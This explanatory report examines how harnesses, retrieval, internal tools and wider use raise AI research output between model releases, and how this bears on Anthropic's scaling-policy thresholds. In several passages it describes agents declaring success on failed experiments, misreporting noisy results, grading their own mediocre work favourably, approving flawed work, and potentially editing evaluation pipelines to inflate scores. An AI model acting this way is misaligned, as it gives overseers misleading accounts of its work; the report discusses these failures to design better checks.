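# Research automation gains from harnesses and internal tools between AI model releases

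## What can change around an AI model without a new release?

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which a company adjusts during training. A release is the launch of a model to outside users. The company usually publishes a system card at the same time, reporting the tests it ran and how dangerous it judges the model to be. In the weeks or months before the next release, the model's weights stay the same, but people often get more work out of it because engineers keep rebuilding the software around it and more people find uses for it.

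Some of that work is AI research itself. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in July 2025, counts any scientific or engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems as AI research and development (AI R&D). This includes creating new tools for models to use, so an engineer who improves the software around a model is doing AI research too. The report uses "automation" for any use of AI that speeds up such work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for AI carrying out parts of the work, whether or not anything gets faster. The second usage is safer because AI systems could perform a large share of the work of building AI systems while the field moves only a little faster, and the safety threshold described below depends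 on that difference.

### One experiment, from request to result

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a change to a training recipe helps. The recipe is the set of choices that govern a training run, such as which data to use, in what order, and how much to change the weights at each update. She proposes shrinking the updates faster towards the end of the run and wants to try this on a small model before anyone pays for a large run. Chan and colleagues divide AI research into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. She has come up with the idea herself and types one sentence asking an AI model to do the rest.

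On its own, a model can only respond to that sentence with more text. It cannot open a file, start a job or carry anything over from earlier sessions. The harness, which many researchers call a "scaffold", is the software that turns the model into an agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. It consists of prompts, tools, some form of memory, a control loop and checks. Here the harness combines the researcher's sentence with its standing instructions, a list of available tools and a page of notes on the company's code, and passes all of this to the model. The model outputs a short plan and a line naming the configuration file it needs. The harness recognises that line as a tool call, opens the file, adds the contents to the text and runs the model again. The rest of the task repeats this loop, perhaps a hundred times.

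On the next pass the model writes the altered configuration. The harness saves it and runs a quick test, which fails because one setting has a different name in this codebase. The harness adds the error message to the model's text, and the model corrects the name in its next output. Then the model writes a command for six training runs, three with the old recipe and three with the new, each from a different random starting point. The harness may hold the command until a person approves the expense. A job scheduler then finds free processors. The model is idle for the next five hours while a monitoring script checks the logs, calling the model only if a run crashes.

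When the runs finish, the harness collects the final error figures, where lower is better. Suppose the old recipe ended at 2.41, 2.42 and 2.43, and the new one at 2.39, 2.40 and 2.42. The new recipe's average is lower by about 0.017, but runs of the same recipe differ by 0.02 or 0.03, so six runs are too few to show which recipe is better. The model should say so and propose more runs, but it may instead report an improvement. A check in the harness that rejects any report without the spread between runs can lead the same model to correct this mistake.

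So the model wrote the plan and the code and interpreted the numbers. The harness and the company's other systems provided the file, the error record, the processors and the numbers, and handled the five-hour wait. The tooling consists of the harness, those internal developer tools, retrieval systems (software that finds and fetches relevant documents) and workflow links.

The example is invented, but people at AI companies do work this way. Toner and colleagues quote an Anthropic publication on how the company's staff use Claude Code, its harness for coding. New data scientists give it the entire codebase, and it picks out the relevant notes files and traces which data sources feed which dashboards. Security engineers give it the record of a crash and the documentation. Anthropic is describing its own product, but Toner and colleagues add that private conversations, some of them at the workshop,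 confirmed that this usage is real and widespread. It is less clear how much AI is used in the other stages. Chan and colleagues found limited data on how well AI systems monitor and repair large training runs. They also cite an early experiment on choosing ideas, in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

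### New weights, better tooling, wider use

Three things can change at a company while the model it sells stays the same. The company may start using new weights internally, keep the same weights and improve the tooling, or keep both and use them more, with more staff, agents or computation.

New weights are the change most easily mistaken for something else. Internal deployment is a company's use of its own models, released or not, and according to Toner and colleagues, researchers often start working with new models before the public can. Even close readers can have trouble telling internal models from released ones. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 within days. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the estimate concerned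 a different, internal model, and that the version METR had tested was an early relative of Mythos 5.2, stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

A company's output can rise between releases because it is using an unreleased model or because it has built a better harness, and the two look the same from outside. Telling them apart requires a fixed model, one whose weights stay the same while something around it changes. If a team adopts new weights and a new harness in the same week, it cannot tell from its productivity figures which one caused any gain. Even light extra training on the company's own code produces new weights, so any gain from it should be counted as coming from an unreleased model.

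The distinction matters in practice because companies write rules around new weights. *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность*, an article on the Russian technology site The Geek, reports that Anthropic introduced a trial restriction at the end of November 2026. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, the company will not use it for research aimed at building more powerful models, though safety research is exempt. Because the period starts when training ends, a much better harness around last month's model would not trigger a new one.

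In the experiment above, if the harness included a search tool over the company's old experiments, the model's first output might include a note that a colleague tried the same recipe in the spring. A script that compares the data used in both sets of runs would prevent a whole class of false results. Neither tool changes the model's weights. Evaluators call the deliberate version of such work elicitation, which means trying to get the best performance out of a fixed model through prompting, tools, harness design or extra computation. A test result always depends on how much elicitation the testers did. Looking back in October 2024 on its first year of safety testing, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason in steps. It considered the risk of a serious underestimate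 low.

Wider use can raise a company's research output without any engineering, as when a second team starts using the agent that the first team has used since March. Spending more computation on each task can do the same. Suppose a model solves a task in one attempt out of five. Ten independent attempts then produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Researchers call the average success rate of a single attempt pass@1, and the share of tasks solved at least once in *k* attempts pass@*k*. The gain shrinks when tasks vary in difficulty. A model that succeeds 40% of the time on half the tasks and never on the others also has a pass@1 of 20%, but its pass@10 is just under 50%. A person or program also has to find the successful attempt among the ten, which takes little effort for code with tests but much more for a claim about a training recipe.

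Recent demonstrations use far more than ten attempts. Punto Informatico's *Claude Fable 5.2 progetta un sistema operativo completo*, an Italian news report of November 2026, describes how one Anthropic engineer gave Claude Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked it to build a prototype operating system. Over eight days the model coordinated more than 1,000 agents that wrote, tested and revised the code, and the result starts up on a laptop. This is a promotional demonstration by the company selling the model, and there is no single-agent run to show how much the other agents added. It is also hard to classify as either wider use or tooling, since someone has to build the software that keeps a thousand agents from overwriting each other's files. The two kinds of gain usually arrive together, and neither needs a new model.

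### Frontier safety frameworks and their thresholds

The companies that build the most capable AI models, known as "frontier" models, have published policies for handling catastrophic risks, called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic first issued its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the first version set out the protections required at each level of capability, and that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time. GovAI adds that these frameworks became a foundation for legislation, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

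In October 2024, Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* defined capability thresholds as specific abilities that, if a model reached them, would require stronger safeguards than the current baseline. Anthropic has since loosened the link between thresholds and safeguards. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, each threshold has a list of measures the company plans to take whatever its rivals do, and a more demanding list that it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone. The policy's table now has the heading "Capability or usage threshold", so a threshold can concern what people do with a model as well as what the model could do.

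One threshold covers automated research. Anthropic evaluates AI research ahead of fields such as energy or weapons development because it probably suits current systems best and is easier to assess. The company also reasons that faster AI research could by itself very quickly bring about all the other dangers in the policy. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace its entire staff of research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. It is also met by "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, a term Anthropic has had to redefine repeatedly.

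In version 3.0, of February 2026, Anthropic wrote of compressing two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers noticed that this could mean either of two things, a doubling of the rate at which AI capabilities improve or a doubling of researchers' productivity. On 2 April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities, and not productivity. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), issued that day, acceleration counts as dramatic when two conditions hold:

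- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities, compared with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research.
- It must be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automating research or engineering, rather than from more staff, more computing power or general productivity, so that a continuing trend could bring still greater acceleration.

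In an example from a footnote to the policy, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Because the gains multiply, two years' worth of progress in one year would be an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9).

Productivity is the wrong measure because a company's tools could double what each researcher gets done and still leave it well short of the threshold. Using the same numbers, suppose AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, so that algorithms improve 9-fold in a year instead of 3-fold, while computing power still triples. The total gain is 27-fold, or one and a half normal years of progress. To reach 81-fold with the same growth in computing power, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three times the normal pace. Doubling researchers' output might not even double the pace of algorithmic progress, since they may be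 waiting for processors.

Version 3.4, released in July, changed the wording again. It keeps the doubling but also requires progress to run at twice the fastest pace sustained over at least three generations of models without significant AI help. A continuing trend must now seem *likely* to bring greater acceleration, whereas the April version required only that it could. Anthropic made the change after discussing a case in which overall progress is steady or slowing but would be far slower without AI. The April text could be read as counting that case as a crossing. The July text excludes it because Anthropic wants to catch the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI at a growing rate. The company concedes that this has been hard to put into operational terms. The July definition was still current when *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) examined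 Anthropic's statement to investors that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models.

### A threshold without a launch

Companies make many of these judgements when they launch a model. In a typical example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, rated the risk from automated AI research as low, based on tests before deployment. Anthropic found that the model remained well below its human researchers and engineers, and that the model's contribution to the pace of internal research was in line with current trends. METR reached the same conclusion in external testing. Such a finding describes one model with the tools and habits of use that existed at the time of testing.

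It is hard to tell when models crossed the threshold, even with good access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking they had not. Acceleration of this kind reflects the combined effects of internal models, tooling and wider use, so the disagreement is little evidence about the effect of tooling alone.

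Under a framework, a developer tests a model at launch, compares the result with a threshold and publishes its conclusion, perhaps with a wider risk report every few months. After the model passes, the developer's engineers keep improving the harness, connecting more internal tools and running more agents on the same weights. Each change may be too small to seem significant, but together they could take the company past the threshold without a new release.

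## How do harnesses, retrieval and internal tools get more research out of the same model?

A language model with very little software around it fails at research in fairly predictable ways. *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (Weng, 2026) describes a test in which Trehan and Chopra gave models a few basic tools for searching and handling files, then asked them to turn research ideas into papers. Human experts chose four ideas for the full attempt, and only one became a finished paper. The models relied on outdated libraries and commands from their training data. They tended to replace the proposed method with a simpler one when the code became difficult. They lost important details over long projects and declared success on noisy or failed experiments. They also lacked a researcher's sense of which results were plausible and which experiments would answer the question.

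Engineers can do a lot to reduce stale commands, lost details and false claims of success without changing the model's weights. Poor judgement about what to study is much harder to fix this way. Most of the published detail comes from engineers at AI companies describing their own products, who usually write about building software rather than running experiments. Their accounts are therefore better evidence of how the methods work than of how much they help.

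### The control loop

A model that replies only once has to guess at everything it cannot see. The control loop avoids this by returning the result of each action to the model, which is how the model corrected the misnamed setting in the training-recipe experiment. In the usual cycle, as Weng describes it, the model plans, acts, observes or tests the result, improves its work and repeats until it reaches the goal. It may also stop to ask the user to clarify a vague request.

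SWE-agent, a research harness from 2024, was an early demonstration of this loop on real software bugs. Its simpler descendant, mini-SWE-agent, can give the model just one tool, for running commands. *Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares more elaborate harnesses against it. According to Weng, the main coding agents now offer much the same tools for searching and editing files, running commands, looking things up on the web, starting background jobs and handing tasks to other agents.

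The loop can end too soon if the model stops with the job half done, so some engineers put a second loop around the first. *Self-Improving Coding Agents* (Osmani) gives a script of a few lines that runs the agent on a fixed prompt, saves the output to a progress file and restarts the agent if the file contains no completion marker. But the agent writes the marker itself, so this loop also ends too soon if the agent writes it before the job is done. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a stricter version at OpenAI, where a small team built a software product with Codex, the company's coding agent, and wrote none of the code by hand. There, the loop continues until every agent reviewing a change approves it.

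*EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed research group, tracked what happens when agents keep going round the loop for 12 hours or more on each of 134 difficult tasks. The group ran five existing models through Codex or Claude Code and describes no step that retrained them, so anything an agent learned during a run had to stay in its context or its files. Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far closely followed the curve

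S(t) = C / (1 + (h/t)^β)

where t is the time spent, C is the score at which the curve levels off, h is the time it takes to reach half of C, and β sets how steep the rise is. If β is 1, for example, the average reaches half its ceiling at time h, three quarters at 3h and nine tenths at 9h. More time keeps helping, but each further gain takes longer. Single tasks looked much messier, with long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs. And because S counts the best score so far, the curve hides the times when an agent made its work worse.

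A model may come to depend on the harness it was trained with, so engineers who rebuild that harness after release could lose some performance before they gain any. OpenAI, for example, trains its Codex models with the Codex harness present, according to an OpenAI engineer cited by the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

### Keeping track of a long task

Everything the model reads or writes during a task takes up room in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. File contents, error messages and training logs fill it quickly. An engineer at Anthropic reports that models tend to lose coherence on long tasks as the window fills. Some also start wrapping up early as they approach what they take to be the limit, which the company calls "context anxiety".

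A harness can shorten the conversation history by compaction, which replaces the earlier part with a summary and lets the same agent continue. It can also do a context reset, which clears the context window and starts a new agent with a handoff note on the state of the work and the next steps. Compaction preserves continuity, but Anthropic found that it did not eliminate context anxiety. A reset did, but it adds computation, delay and complexity, and it works only if the note contains everything the next agent needs.

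Both methods discard information. Suppose the harness compacts the training-recipe experiment after the runs finish, and the summary records only that the new recipe was better by 0.017. The model can no longer see the six separate results, which show that the difference is too small to trust. Weng's remedy is to keep logs, code changes and error records in files that the model can open when needed. The summary can then be short, because it only has to include the files' locations.

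Files also carry information from one session to the next. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, an outside summary of an Anthropic engineering post, lists what goes wrong when each session starts with no memory of the last. An agent tries to do everything at once and runs out of context halfway, leaving broken code with no documentation. A later agent sees the progress so far and declares the whole project finished. Agents also mark features as complete without testing them from end to end. In Anthropic's harness, one agent first broke the specification into a task list. A coding agent then worked through one feature at a time and left written records for the next agent.

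Parts of a harness can become unnecessary with a newer model. Context resets were essential with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to finish early, but Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not, so Anthropic's engineer dropped them. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that a harness encodes assumptions about what the model cannot do alone, and that these can become outdated as models improve. The benefit of a harness therefore depends on the model. When Ye and colleagues gave two models the same improved harness on a test of simulated apps, DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved a great deal, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already scored 96% without it, did not improve.

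### Checking the work

The loop only helps if the model detects errors. A crash is obvious, but a wrong result can look like a right one, and small errors add up over a long task. Suppose an experiment takes ten steps, the model gets each step right 90% of the time, and any error ruins the result. The experiment then succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If a check after each step catches and repairs half of the errors, each step comes out right 95% of the time, and the same model succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Over twenty steps, the check would raise the success rate from 12% to 36%, so checking matters more as tasks get longer.

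This calculation assumes that the check never spoils a correct step. If it spoiled one correct step in 18, the new errors would cancel the whole gain. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If the model misread the request at the start, a checker that misread it in the same way would miss the error at all ten steps.

The checks that take the least compute are ordinary programs. Lopopolo's team had Codex write linters, which are programs that scan code for broken rules, with error messages worded as instructions for fixing the problem. The harness passes these messages to the agent, so the agent gets repair instructions along with each error. The team used the linters to enforce structural rules, such as which parts of the program may depend on which others, and let the agent choose how to write the code within those limits.

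Some qualities are hard to test with a program, so engineers use a second model as a grader. Anthropic's engineer found that agents grading their own work tend to praise it confidently even when a person can see that it is mediocre. A separate grader is also lenient at first, but making it sceptical is much easier than making an agent critical of its own work. The engineer built a harness with three agents. A planner expanded a short request into a full specification, a generator wrote the software, and an evaluator clicked through the running program as a user would. Before each stage of work, the generator and the evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished. The agreement for one stage, a level editor for a video game, had 27 criteria. If the work fell short on any of the evaluator's grading criteria, the stage failed and the generator received a detailed list of faults.

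The evaluator needed a lot of tuning. In early runs, Claude would identify a real problem, then argue that it was unimportant and approve the work anyway. The engineer read the evaluator's logs, looked for judgements they disagreed with, and rewrote the instructions, repeating this several times before the grading seemed reasonable. The engineer improved the grading by writing their own judgement into the prompt, without retraining the model.

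Anthropic compared this harness with a single agent. Both used Claude Opus 4.5 and received the same one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games. The single agent's program looked fine, but its games did not respond to the controls. The harness's program had minor flaws but produced a working game, and it cost more than 20 times as much. This was one pair of runs, judged by the engineer who built the harness. The harness also included a planner and used far more computation, so the comparison cannot show how much the evaluator contributed. Later, with Claude Opus 4.6, the evaluator was unnecessary on tasks the model could already do reliably. On harder tasks it still caught gaps, such as a music program's recording button that switched on and off without capturing any sound.

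Research is harder to check than software. Weng notes that many research claims have no fast, precise test, and that an agent improving its work against a score may learn to exploit the score. *EdgeBench* reduces this risk by letting the agent run its own tests without limit but requiring it to submit its work to a separate judge for feedback from hidden tests. An AI company can similarly keep some evaluation data where its agents cannot read it. But only an expensive experiment can test claims such as "this recipe will also help on a much larger model".

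### Several attempts, and several agents

The benefit of repeated attempts depends on how reliably a person or a grader can pick out a correct one. Suppose an agent runs the ten-step experiment four times without any checks. The probability that at least one run is correct is 1 − 0.65⁴, or about 82%. Now suppose a grader accepts every correct run and a quarter of the wrong ones, and the harness picks at random among the accepted runs. An accepted run is correct only 68% of the time, and sometimes no run is accepted, so the harness returns a correct result in about 64% of cases. More attempts cannot raise this above 68%, because the grader still accepts some wrong runs. A single run with a check after each step does almost as well, at 60%.

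An earlier version of a piece of work is sometimes better than the latest one. An Anthropic engineer had a generator redesign web pages 5 to 15 times in response to an evaluator's criticism. Scores generally rose, but the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. A harness that saves every version lets a person or a grader go back to an earlier one.

*EdgeBench* found that agents did better when they built on continuous experience than when they restarted independently. An agent six hours into a long task has a record of what failed, which a fresh attempt would have to rediscover. Independent attempts are therefore better suited to short tasks with a reliable final test than to long investigations. They also help less when they resemble each other. Weng warns that search methods that reward past success tend to produce variations on a single solution, in which case the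 calculation above would overstate the benefit of running four attempts.

A main agent can divide a task among other agents, called subagents, and collect their results, whereas parallel attempts each repeat the whole task. For example, a subagent might read a hundred old experiment logs and summarize them in a paragraph, which keeps the logs out of the main agent's context window. Weng compares the main agent's role to managing processes on a computer, since it has to start jobs, inspect their logs, cancel the ones that fail and merge the results. She recommends storing each subagent's output in files. If the output exists only in a temporary conversation, the main agent cannot recover it after an interruption or check later how the subagent reached its answer.

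### Facts the model never learned

Training cannot teach a model what was not in the training data. *EdgeBench* gives private records and internal tools as examples, and a company's research depends heavily on both. A model may have learned a great deal about training neural networks in general, but not the command that starts a job on the company's processors, or that a colleague tried the same recipe in the spring. Without that information, it uses whatever was common in its training data, which explains the outdated commands in Trehan and Chopra's experiment.

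Retrieval supplies the missing facts during the task. The model writes a search query, a tool returns matching files or passages, the model opens the most promising ones, and the harness adds their contents to the model's context. The search can be simple. The standard tools in Weng's list of coding-agent features find files by name and search them for a piece of text. It is harder to make sure that the right information exists in a form the agent can find.

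Lopopolo's team first put all its guidance into one large instruction file. The file took up space the agent needed for the task, and it gave so many rules that none of them stood out. It also went out of date quickly and was hard to check. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that tells the agent which documents to open for more detail. Those documents are in the same repository as the code. Programs check that they are current and correctly linked, and an agent that runs regularly looks for descriptions that no longer match the code and proposes corrections.

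The team also had to write down things its members already knew. Codex had no access to agreements reached in chat threads, just as an engineer who joined three months later would not know about them. Once someone recorded an agreement in the repository, every later run could use it. This is one way a fixed model can become more useful as a company's written knowledge grows.

Records of failed experiments may be the most valuable ones for research. Weng argues that models may be bad at deciding when to give up on an idea, partly because researchers mostly publish successes, and she wants research harnesses to preserve failed attempts so that agents can avoid repeating them. But if the colleague's experiment in the spring used different data, a brief note that the recipe "did not work" could lead an agent to drop a good idea. The log needs to include the data, the settings and the spread between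 runs along with the conclusion.

### Opening internal tools to agents

Raschka observes in *Components of A Coding Agent* that a model can seem much more capable inside a coding agent than in an ordinary chat window. Part of the reason is that in a chat window, the user has to do a tool's work by copying out the code, running it, and pasting the error back in. Claude Code grew from a small program that told an Anthropic engineer what music was playing. It spread rapidly inside the company after it gained access to the file system, according to the software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer.

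Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the amount of code each engineer merged was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code rather than only suggesting it. The timing is consistent with tool access causing the increase, but Anthropic also released better models that year, and the two effects cannot be separated using these figures.

As Codex wrote more code for a team at OpenAI, people could not test it fast enough. The team changed the product so the agent could start a separate copy for each proposed change, and gave the agent control of a web browser so it could reproduce a bug and confirm that a fix worked. It also gave Codex search access to each copy's logs and performance measurements. An engineer could then ask for the service to start in under 800 milliseconds, and the agent could measure the startup time, change the code and measure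 again. Before it had this access, the same model would have had to guess whether its code was fast enough. Lopopolo says that single runs now regularly last more than six hours, often while the engineers are asleep.

An AI research team has its own versions of these tools. An agent can use a job launcher to start and cancel training runs, an evaluation pipeline to score the resulting models, and debugging access to find out why a run crashed. Suppose one of the six runs in the training-recipe experiment runs out of memory at two in the morning. If the agent has access to the logs and the launcher, it can fix the problem and restart the run instead of waiting for the researcher to arrive, which saves most of a night.

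The agent could also make a mistake that is hard to spot. An easy way to save memory is to process fewer examples at a time, but doing this in only one of the six runs would spoil the comparison between the recipes. A good launcher would block a settings change that applies to only one run, or at least record it in the final report. An agent that can edit the evaluation pipeline could also raise a model's score without improving the model. Weng suggests that, where agents are also improving the harness, the evaluator and permission controls should stay outside the part of the system the agents can change.

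### Getting work to agents and back

A capable agent gets less done when people are slow to assign it tasks or review its results. In Lopopolo's team, an engineer describes the work in a prompt, and Codex writes the code and submits a proposed change. Codex reviews the change, asks other agents to review it and responds to their comments. People may review it too but do not have to. Codex itself often merges the change into the product, and it refers a decision to a person only when the decision needs human judgement.

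The team began with three engineers, grew to seven, and merged about 1,500 changes in five months. Lopopolo estimates that the work would have taken about ten times as long by hand, but there was no comparison team. He says others should not expect the same results without a similar investment in their own tools. He says GPT-5 wrote the first code but does not say whether the team kept using it, so some of the progress may have come from newer models.

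When agents speed up one step of the work, another step soon becomes the bottleneck. The team spent every Friday cleaning up poor code that Codex had written and then copied elsewhere. It later put its standards into fixed rules and had background agents search for violations and propose repairs, most of which a person could review in under a minute. At Anthropic, the number of changes merged each day grew more than tenfold, and the system for storing and combining code then became the biggest obstacle to development, according to the Anthropic engineering blog. A better model would not have removed that obstacle. The company moved to its own replacement for the system in five months.

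The time people spend on each result also limits how many agents they can direct. If an agent works for *T* minutes and then needs *R* minutes of a person's attention, one person can keep at most 1 + *T*/*R* agents busy. With an hour of work and 15 minutes of review, the limit is five agents. If better tests cut the review to five minutes, the limit rises to 13. If the agent can instead work for six hours before it needs 15 minutes of review, the limit is 25. The practical number is lower, because several agents may finish at once and people lose time switching between tasks. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that a growing number of OpenAI's researchers were running four or more agents at once.

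Fast review suits some kinds of work better than others. Lopopolo's team lets most changes through quickly because its agents can correct mistakes easily, while waiting for a person causes long delays. In research, a false finding can waste far more work than went into the experiment that produced it, since other people may spend months building on it. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the OpenAI account published on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, argues that a good harness should direct human input to where it matters most. In the training-recipe experiment, a program can check the configuration file, so the researcher's 15 minutes are better spent on whether she can learn anything about the large model from a result on a small one.

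## How large are the gains when only the harness changes?

When researchers run the same model on the same tasks in different harnesses, the published results range from no detectable gain to a success rate more than three times as high. The harnesses often differ in their tools or computing budgets as well as their design, and sometimes the people running the test built the one that scored highest.

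### Measuring gains in training compute

A ten-point rise on a mathematics exam may reflect a very different improvement from a ten-point rise on a coding test. To put such gains on a common scale, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimate the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the new technique.

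The calculation starts with a model that took an amount of computation C to train. Researchers measure the model's score, add the technique and measure the higher score. They then estimate C′, the computation it would take to train a model that reaches the higher score without the technique. The compute-equivalent gain is

C′ / C

Suppose a harness raises a model's score from 40% to 55%. If models without the harness need five times as much training computation to reach 55%, the gain is 5.

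Toolformer's developers gave a language model with 6.7 billion weights extra training in using a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It then outscored GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much computation to train as the smaller model. Because the smaller model beat GPT-3, they estimate that the gain was equivalent to increasing its training computation more than 20-fold. The extra training took about 0.1% as much computation as the original training.

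Toolformer's extra training changed the model's weights. LATS comes closer to a change in the harness alone. It lets a model search through several possible solutions and use its mistakes to improve later attempts. On a set of short programming problems, LATS had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 10 over the same kind of model with a few worked examples in its prompt. It needed no extra training, but each answer took about 80 times as much computation.

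Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5, and the survey suggested that safety tests at release might need a margin for such gains. However, it took its figures from other papers and expressed little confidence in any single estimate. A gain of 20 on arithmetic also does not make a model as good overall as one with 20 times the training, because a calculator only helps with calculations, while more training tends to help with almost everything. The method also needs a series of comparable models with known training computation, which companies now rarely disclose. More recent studies mostly report changes in score or cost.

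### Which models gain?

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard publishes the accuracy and cost of AI agents on tests of coding, web browsing, scientific reasoning and other skills. It typically runs each model in a general-purpose harness and in one built for the test. *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) used its results for 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek to examine how much the harness mattered.

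In the most extreme cases, a specialised harness reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. The researchers had earlier estimated that algorithmic progress cuts the price of a given level of performance about tenfold each year, so they equate a hundredfold saving with roughly two years of progress. But this figure compares the best results at each price in each harness, and those results can come from different models, so some of the saving may be due to the model rather than the harness.

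Other parts of the analysis compare the same model in different harnesses. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific programming, a harness that has the agent debug its own code consistently made models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, a set of questions that require searching the web and reading files, the specialised harness helped some models and made others worse. Any two models kept their relative order across harnesses only about 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

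Gundlach and colleagues then asked whether the harness or the model explained more of the variation in scores. Cost and the choice of test together explained about 52% of it. Adding the harness's identity improved the prediction more than adding the model's. But all 18 models were near the frontier when they came out, and the model might well matter more on a leaderboard that included much weaker ones.

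The authors point out several other weaknesses:

- They measured most effects against one general-purpose harness, in which the model acts by writing Python code. A baseline without tools would have made many of the other harnesses look far better.
- The specialised harnesses may fit their own tests too closely to work well elsewhere.
- There is too little data over time to show whether harnesses are improving or how much room for improvement is left.
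- Claude Opus carried out and reviewed the data analysis under the authors' guidance. The code is public, so others can check it.

Two runs on a leaderboard can also differ in ways that aren't controlled. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a controlled experiment on some of the same questions, publishing the predictions and planned analysis before collecting any data. Five models each attempted 139 questions three times in each of three harnesses. The first, ReAct, is just the basic control loop. The second divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress. In the third, the model writes a complete plan without using any tools, then carries it out in a fresh context.

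The largest difference was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. These figures exclude runs that crashed because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's service. If the crashed runs count as wrong answers, the gap between Opus's best and worst harness is 14 points instead of 28. Counting them penalises a harness for a fault it did not cause, but excluding them could mislead, because the fault affected web pages the agent tried to fetch and so may have removed an unusual set of questions.

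The experiment contradicted Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the harness. With the crashed runs left out, the gap on the easier questions did shrink, from 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the three Claude models, to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. But on the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, in the same order. This may be because a strong model needs little help with questions it can already answer but benefits from a better harness on harder ones.

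For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the gaps between the best and worst scores were only 4 and 6 points. These are weak evidence of any effect, because three equally good harnesses would show a small gap by chance.

The ReAct harness also had different tools from the other two, with a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. Opus gained about the same amount from each of the two more structured harnesses, so its improvement over ReAct may come from the tools, the added planning or both. The two structured harnesses had identical tools, so tool differences don't confound the comparison between them. On the harder questions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86% when it planned first and 75% with the planner, actor and rater. On the easier questions, planning first was clearly the worst choice for Haiku, which scored 23%.

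These gains did not come from using more computation. On the harder questions, ReAct made 22 tool calls per attempt on average, compared with about 9 and 6 for the other harnesses. It also recovered less often from failed tool calls. However, to save money, Starace switched off the models' extended reasoning, which the original plan had left on. With it on, a harness that adds planning might help less, because the model could already think at length before acting.

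### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, published the model's results in two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The headline scores were 62.7% and 99.9%.

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for managing context. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations. The two headline scores also come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The full results, with the cost of each run, allow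 a comparison at equal effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | about $37,000 | about $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | about $48,000 | about $19,000 |
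| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | about $38,000 | about $21,000 |
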